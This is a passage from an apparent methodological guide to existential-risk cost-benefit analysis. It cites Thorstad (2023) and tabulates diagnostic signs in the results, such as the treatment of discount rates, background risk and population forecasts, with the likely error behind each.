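A reviewer can find many errors by changing one input and checking how the result changes. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time, ignoring other dangers, and neglecting how population changes. The table includes a test for each of these mistakes and for the errors found earlier.

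| Sign in the results | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Raising the growth forecast sharply lowers the value of future lives | The appraisal discounts lives for growth but keeps their value constant |
| At ρ = 0, a life-year in 50 years has several times the present value of one today | The value of life rises with income, but the discount rate leaves out growth |
| Extinction appears less bad than missing out on faster growth | The appraisal counts extinction only as lost consumption |
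| The chance of being alive in year 200 is the same with and without a programme that prevents extinction | Both cases use the same hazard |
| A ten-year programme lowers the risk in every later century | The analyst has treated a reduction in one period as permanent |
| Adding other extinction risks does not shorten the expected future | The appraisal ignores background risk |
| Almost all the benefit comes from a future population much larger than today's | The population forecast needs its own justification |
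| Total spending exceeds the value of removing the whole risk | Costs and benefits use different units of time |
| The recommended budget stays high even when spending has no effect on the risk | The analyst has treated willingness to pay as a budget |
| Changing ρ from 1% to zero multiplies the benefit by ten or more | No error in itself, but the result depends on future generations and should be shown with and without them |
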